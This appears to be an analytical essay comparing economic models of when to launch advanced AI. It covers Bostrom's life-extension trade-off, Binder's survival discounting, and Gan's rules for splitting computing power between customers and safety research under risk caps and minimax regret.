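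Safety progress is unlikely to stay constant. In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom assumes that it is fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. With the same objective, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then wait for some months or a few years. How long to wait depends on assumed rates of progress that nobody has measured.

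### Why discounting can delay or hasten the launch

Bostrom notes that pure time preference delays the launch when life after AI is no better than life now, and hastens it when life after AI is much better. The table shows the best wait in the test case, in years:

| Quality of life after AI | ρ = 0% | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
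| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Without discounting, the quality of life after a successful launch hardly affects the best plan. Such a launch is already worth so many extra years that the aim is to live to see one, and making those years better doesn't change the best way to do that.

An impatient person cares more about the next few years. Without a launch, they get a year of ordinary life, barring an ordinary death. With a launch, they get a year that is q times as good, but only if the launch succeeds, which has probability 1 − P. When q is 1, the launch offers less than ordinary life in the short run, and its advantage comes from later centuries, which an impatient person heavily discounts. Greater impatience (a higher ρ) therefore favours waiting. When q is 10 and the launch has a 50% chance of success, it offers five times as much as ordinary life in the short run, so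 a higher ρ favours launching.

Differentiating the formula for P* with respect to ρ gives the exact turning point. A higher ρ hastens the launch if

q > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r.

In the test case, the turning point is 1.23, so life after AI has to be only 23% better for impatience to make the best launch date earlier. The turning point is higher when safety progress is slow. If launch risk falls by 1% a year, it is 3.4, so life twice as good is not enough. In Bostrom's own results at that rate, with an initial risk of 80% and life twice as good after AI, raising ρ from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 22 years to 31.

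Someone who cared almost entirely about the immediate future would accept a launch risk of up to 1 − 1/q, where q is how good life after AI is relative to life before it. They would accept no risk if life after AI were no better, and up to 90% if it were ten times as good. A planner who discounts the future therefore needs an estimate of q, and plausible estimates vary greatly.

Binder's objective has no such reversal. It gives no value to the years before the launch, so a planner who discounts the date of success adds ρ to δ. In the test case, adding 3% shortens the wait from 38 years to about 7.5. The reversal arises because Bostrom's planner also values the ordinary years people live while they wait.

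### Risk aversion

These results assume that a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40 years. Most people probably don't value extra years that way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

Bostrom allows for this by raising a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted life-years to the power 1 − γ. Here γ measures risk aversion about length of life, not about consumption as in the growth models. Studies of how people value longer lives suggest values of about 0.15 to 0.35, and Bostrom mostly uses 0.26. If we treat the two life expectancies as certain lifespans, a γ of 0.26 makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97% to 93%.

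Risk aversion has a moderate effect on the launch date. In the test case with a ρ of 3% and life twice as good after AI, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. At the ends of the range for γ, the wait is 7.7 and 9.0 years.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that people are far more cautious than this. He expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. In Bostrom's formula, turning down 1,400 years of life over a 1% risk of death would require a γ of almost 1, about three times the top of the range. But the studies behind that range asked about ordinary lifespans, and people may think differently about a gamble over centuries or over everyone's lives at once.

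### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs from person to person, partly because people have different amounts of life left. In the test case without discounting, someone who can expect another 10 years should want AI launched after about 4 months, when the risk is still 48%. Someone who can expect another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13%. Poor health or poverty also makes an early launch more attractive, since people whose current lives are worse have less to lose and more to gain.

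A planner may give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Suppose half the population has 10 expected years left and half has 60. The best wait before launch is 4.2 years if everyone's life-years count equally, but 2.4 years if the shorter-lived group's life-years count double. Bostrom concludes that priority to the worse off probably favours an earlier launch, and adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger.

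The best launch date depends on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left, but has already had more life than a 20-year-old may ever get. On a view Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the strongest claim to protection from a risky launch, and the best date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now often accompany it, which a successful AI might remove. That is a reasonable reply about the value of life after AI, but it doesn't settle whether someone who has already lived 80 years has the same claim as someone who has lived 20. Bostrom answers that separately with an example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without treatment. He thinks the younger has no stronger claim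 to it.

### Is it right to count only people who already exist?

Bostrom opens the online version of the paper by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned a second analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, and doesn't recommend a particular policy.

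The discussion under the post, on the forum LessWrong, was mostly about the objective. The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the view he analysed isn't the one he would endorse all things considered, but it could be one part of a more complex ethical view, and he thinks it worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that the effects of concern for family roughly cancel, because grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren while young people would hurry for the sake of their grandparents.

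That reply covers only relatives who are already alive. Haggstrom objects that it leaves out the preferences many people have about future generations. A planner who cares only about people alive today would still have to count those preferences, which would lower the acceptable launch risk.

Oliver Habryka, another commenter, argued that earlier generations who followed the same reasoning would have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom's formula implies something similar. A generation that expected no safety progress in its lifetime would gain nothing by waiting, so even a 3% chance of 1,400-year lives would have justified risking human extinction. People who reject that conclusion give some weight to later generations, which include their own.

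The commenters also disagreed about how much weight people actually give to the future. Habryka cited climate policy and nuclear waste storage, where governments plan for decades or centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens and leave future citizens large debts. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. None of this evidence supports giving future people zero weight. Habryka argued that caring less about them is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

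Even a modest weight on making the future safer changes the launch date a lot. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for a safer future. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Applying the same method to the test case lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cuts the launch risk from 19% to about 6%. A 10% sacrifice allows this much extra safety because life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so the first few years of extra delay reduce it very little.

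One can also add the two objectives together. Suppose there is no discounting, the background risk is 0.1% a year, and a safe launch is worth as much to all future generations combined as it is to the people alive today. The best wait in the test case is then about 16 years, with a launch risk of 9%. If a safe launch is worth ten times as much to future generations as to people alive today, the best wait is about 31 years, with a risk of 2%. On the assumptions of *Astronomical Waste*, future people would outweigh present ones by a far larger factor, and the best wait would be Binder's 38 years.

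### Other objections to Bostrom's objective

Bostrom's formulas, like Jones's models, treat a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. One commenter argued that anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the second case, since the survivors could rebuild, yet most people would be horrified by killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom replied that the 97% threshold was not meant to show what risk is acceptable, and that people may object to the second case because it treats survivors and victims so unequally. The comparison is still a problem for anyone who uses the threshold to guide policy.

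The formulas also assume that a failed launch kills everyone painlessly. A commenter worried about a different failure, in which powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in ten led to lives as bad as the lives after a successful launch would be good, and just as long, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97% to 88%. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

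Another commenter complained that the paper doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does model what would happen if it did, and agrees that longer lives could justify a much longer wait. If better medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the best wait in the test case without discounting would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. If medicine achieved as much as AI could, and AI offered no other benefits, there would be no reason to accept any launch risk. The 170,000 deaths a day that the paper cites as a harm of waiting are therefore a reason to fund research on ageing as well as to launch AI early.

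As long as death rates and the pace of research don't change, the acceptable risk stays at 19% while the actual risk keeps falling, so the remaining wait gets shorter. After one year, it is 8.4 years in the test case, down from 9.4. The formula therefore doesn't support a further objection, that people would never launch because each new generation would rerun the model and postpone the date by the same number of years. Bostrom suggests that delay could more plausibly become permanent if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may then have its own reasons to wait for decades.

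Haggstrom's last objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can analyse the trade-offs without saying who should decide, just as a patient can use a calculation of surgical risks and still make the final choice. But unlike a patient, who can refuse surgery, a person can't opt out of a launch that endangers everyone. Changing the weights in the objective wouldn't meet Haggstrom's demand, because a launch could maximise expected life-years for everyone and still lack most people's agreement.

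### When the decision-maker is self-interested

Binder's formula also shows why the people who control AI might launch it too early for everyone else. Most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their country or ideals, than about humanity's. All of these face more dangers than humanity as a whole, so decision-makers use a higher value for δ. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed, for example in a nuclear war, would accept a launch risk of 8.7% in the test case, nine times the level that is best for humanity. It would launch after about 17 years instead of 38.

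Binder concludes from this that publishing safety research could increase the danger. Suppose the launch risk is 12%, so this government is still waiting, and someone publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 8%. The government would now launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%.

In the model with constant progress, however, sharing the technique wouldn't do harm. Without it, the government would wait about three years and then launch at 8.7% risk, which is slightly worse for humanity than launching now at 8%. Sharing does harm only if something would have prevented the later launch or made it much safer, such as an international agreement reached during those three years. A safety researcher deciding whether to publish therefore needs to consider what else could happen during the delay if the technique were withheld.

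## Limits in place of a single objective

Binder and Bostrom arrive at launch dates decades apart because they put different values on survival. A regulator that doesn't want to put a value on survival can decide how much society is willing to give up, and then minimise the risk of catastrophe within that limit.

### Minimising risk within a budget

The economist Li Gan models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The regulator sets the shares of an AI company's computing power that go to customers, capability research and safety research. It aims to minimise the accumulated hazard H, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole development period. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its probability is

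P = 1 − e^(−H).

The hazard rate combines the state risk of using the current model with the step risk of each advance to a stronger one. Both risks are multiplied by e^(−R), where R is the knowledge stock.

The regulator also faces two limits. Customers can lose only a fixed amount of services, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The second limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up. When H is known, minimising it is the same as maximising the chance of a safe transition, so the regulator has Ana's objective with limits added.

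In Gan's main scenario, a company starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to build one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company allocates half of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The risk of catastrophe is 75%, and three-quarters of the accumulated hazard comes in the last three months.

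These inputs are judgments. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also takes from it the guess that strict safety rules would cut the risk to about 40%, and sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same cut. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats the calculations for 25%.

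In the main results, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. All the extra safety research uses computing power taken from customers, so it causes no delay.

| Share of computing power for safety research | Risk, if 75% at full speed | Risk, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
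| High at first, then falling | 51% | 14% |

In the last row, the accumulated hazard falls by about 49% in both columns. Multiplying the hazard by a constant doesn't change the best schedule, so people who disagree about whether the risk is 75% or 25% can still support the same one. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well would lower the remaining 51% by less than one percentage point.

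### Why safety research comes early

The best schedule found starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research. That share then falls back to 5% by around month 15, when capability is halfway along Gan's scale. In the growth models, safety spending instead rises as society gets richer.

The difference comes from the condition for the best division between customers and safety research. At any date when the regulator is free to move computing power between them, the last bit of it must satisfy

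hazard still to come × knowledge gained = ν × services lost.

The shadow value of knowledge equals the hazard still to come, because one more unit of knowledge reduces all later hazard in the same proportion. The multiplier ν expresses the value of lost services in units of hazard. Three of Gan's assumptions make the balance shift towards customers over time.

1. **Services have the same price at every date.** The limit applies to the total loss, so ν is constant. Meanwhile, computing power doubles every six months and the models improve, so one percentage point of computing power gives customers more and more. By month 15, it is worth about four times as much to them as at the start.
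2. **The danger ends with the development period.** A safety result in month 1 protects against nearly all the danger, while one in month 17 protects only against what is left. The growth models have no such end date.
3. **Learning depends on the share of computing power.** A 5% share produces as much safety knowledge in month 1 as in month 18, although it contains eight times as much computing power by then. Waiting therefore makes a percentage point more useful to customers but not to safety researchers.

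The first assumption also depends on how much people value extra services. Gan measures that value as the square root of the quantity of services, which corresponds to a curvature γ of 0.5 in the growth models. If γ were 1, a percentage point of computing power would be worth the same to customers at every date, apart from discounting. If γ were 2, it would be worth less as services grew, which would push safety research later. The growth models mostly use values of 1 or more, so part of the disagreement about timing comes from the choice of γ.

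Under Gan's assumptions, growth in computing power alone makes the ratio of safety research to customer use fall by at least 10% a month. If safety research benefited from more computing power in the same way as customers do, that effect would disappear. The ratio could rise if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5% a month as models improved.

The schedule is front-loaded only relative to customer use. Computing power grows eightfold, so 5% of it at the end is roughly as much as a third of it at the start.

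### A promise that holds however productive research is

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan replaces the minimisation with a second limit. The company must keep the hazard rate below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and every delay within 12 months. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so the regulator has to choose a rule that meets both limits at every productivity it can't rule out.

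Some simple arithmetic shows when this is impossible:

- Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from simply having the final model in use would be about 57 times the ceiling. Research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
- At the productivity assumed in the scenario, this takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power in safety research.
- The company has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12.
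- If research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as assumed, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan also gives a plan that works when productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed value, Gan's results don't show whether a workable plan exists.

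At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers get no services for the first 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13% of the services' value, because services grow so quickly that their five-year value is nearly 14 times their two-year value.

No evidence yet rules out every productivity below the assumed value. If the regulator had such evidence, 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough to keep the promise, and the five-year cost would fall to 4.1%. The risk at the assumed productivity would again be 8%.

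### The exchange rate inside a cap

Gan reports risk and lost services separately, without converting one into the other. But any binding cap implies a rate of exchange between them. If C is the loss of services, minimising H with C capped generally leads to the same schedule as minimising

H + νC

with no cap, for the right value of ν. This is the same multiplier as before. It measures how much further the hazard would fall if the regulator allowed customers to lose one more unit of services.

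The implied rate changes a lot with the cap. The next table uses the best schedules found in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that leave capability research unchanged. The last column gives the average implied rate between each row and the one above it.

| Cap on lost services | Risk of catastrophe | Risk removed per extra 1% of services |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | |
| 11.5% | 51% | 2.1 points |
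| 34.5% | 36% | 0.65 points |
| 69.1% | 30% | 0.17 points |

A regulator who chooses 11.5% over 34.5% accepts a risk of catastrophe 15 percentage points higher in order to keep about four more months' worth of AI services. Few people would knowingly make that choice, but it is easy to make by accident when considering only whether 11.5% sounds like a reasonable sacrifice.

The rate also depends on the forecast. If the risk at full speed is 25%, giving up the same four months' worth of services removes only about 5 points. Someone with a fixed exchange rate would therefore want a looser cap if they thought AI was more dangerous. A cap written into law before anyone knows the danger can't adjust in this way.

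### The case for limits

Limits let people cooperate without agreeing on the value of the future. Someone who cares about trillions of future people would give lost services almost no weight, while someone who cares mainly about the next few years would give them much more. They could still agree on a cap for different reasons, and would then have little left to argue about, because both want the lowest risk the cap allows. Their discount rates hardly matter over such a short period. Ben's weight on success, for example, falls by only 3% in 18 months.

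If people think there is a limit to the sacrifice, a cap on lost services can also express that limit directly. Parfit preferred this kind of limit to a discount rate.

Another advantage is that a well-designed cap can work when the regulator knows less than the company. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a rule that sets a maximum scale for a technology in each period and adjusts that maximum in light of past development. According to Gan's summary, this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways people might learn about the technology's dangers. The regulator can let a company go more slowly than the maximum if it wants to.

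### Where limits go wrong

A limit on the monthly hazard is a poor substitute for a limit on total risk. A company that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% risk of proceeding at full speed. The plan described above does far better only because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

The ceiling can make things worse. Suppose safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, while the risk at full speed is still 75%. A company that slows down just enough to obey the ceiling then needs 52 extra months, and the total risk rises to 95% because the company faces the lower monthly hazard for much longer. This delay would exceed the 12-month deadline, so the regulator would have to give up one of the two limits.

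A ceiling can also rule out the safest plan. In one of Gan's examples, safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, but half of any early knowledge goes out of date. A 12-month pause for safety research then works best if it starts in month 9, which cuts the total risk from 75% to 27%. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause can't start before month 13.5, because earlier research would not protect the final models well enough to keep them under the ceiling. Starting in month 13.5 leaves a total risk of 32%.

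Limits still require some value judgments, because the regulator has to decide how to add up lost services before it can cap them. Gan's square-root rule implies that customers should give up the computing power for extra safety research, as long as they can use all the capacity that becomes free when development ends. If the value of extra services falls off faster, with a power of 0.25 instead of the square root, the company should slow capability research as well. People who disagree about the value of extra AI services can therefore also disagree about whether the computing power for safety should come only from customers or also from capability research.

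The delay limit raises a different problem, because it stands in for a rival whose behaviour the model leaves out. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same development model but has three companies each maximise their own payoff. They race through development in 18 months. If they agreed on a common pace that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 4%. Those payoffs leave out the services customers receive, so 69 months isn't necessarily best for society. But the 12-month limit rules out that pace from the start, and a regulator should want strong evidence about the rival before accepting such a limit.

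An agreement with the rival might relax the limit for a while. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a pause becomes harder to enforce as computing power grows, because a country that secretly resumes development can more quickly reach the frontier at which development paused.

### Hazard is not probability

Minimising accumulated hazard and minimising the probability of catastrophe give the same answer when the regulator knows how well safety research works. They can give different answers when it doesn't. Suppose one policy leads to a hazard of exactly 1, and another is equally likely to lead to 0.1 or 2.1:

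| Policy | Average hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.0 | 63% |
| Uncertain | 1.1 | 49% |

The uncertain policy has the higher average hazard but the lower probability of catastrophe. The probability can't exceed 100%, so extra hazard matters less when the hazard is already high. Reducing the hazard from 5 to 4 lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point, from 99.3% to 98.2%. Reducing it from 0.5 to zero lowers the probability by 39 points.

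A regulator that minimises average hazard will put too much effort into scenarios that are almost hopeless. If the aim is to keep humanity safe, it should minimise the average probability of catastrophe instead.

### Minimax regret

Averaging requires the regulator to say how likely each scenario is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* avoids this with a method called minimax regret. The regulator has to fix constant shares of computing power before it learns how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results still apply to stronger models, whether it also speeds up capabilities, and whether the danger continues after development ends. The method has three steps:

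1. For each possibility, find the lowest probability of catastrophe that the regulator could have achieved within the limits if it had known the truth.
2. Calculate each rule's regret, which is how far its probability of catastrophe exceeds that minimum.
3. Choose the rule whose largest regret is smallest.

Under the 11.5% cap, if customers can use all the freed capacity, the chosen rule puts 14.5% of computing power into safety research and leaves capability research at 50%. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't speed up capabilities, the regret is zero to two decimal places. The largest regret, 5.9 points, occurs in a case where safety research does speed up capabilities. It then brings better models to customers sooner, so a regulator who had known this could have chosen more safety research under the same cap.

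A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If the danger continues at full strength after development ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99% risk, but its regret is zero because no other permitted rule on Gan's list would do better.

The choice between hazard and probability matters here too. In this invented example, each cell gives the accumulated hazard, with the probability of catastrophe in brackets:

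| Rule | Research works well | Research works badly | Largest regret in hazard | Largest regret in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 (39%) | 3.0 (95%) | 0.4 | 30 points |
| B | 0.1 (10%) | 4.0 (98%) | 1.0 | 3 points |

Minimax regret favours A if the regulator measures regret in hazard and B if it measures regret in probability. Gan uses probability, and acknowledges that using hazard could change the ranking of rules in the most dangerous cases. A regulator willing to assign probabilities to the two scenarios could instead minimise the expected probability of catastrophe. It would then choose B unless it was more than about 90% sure that research works badly.
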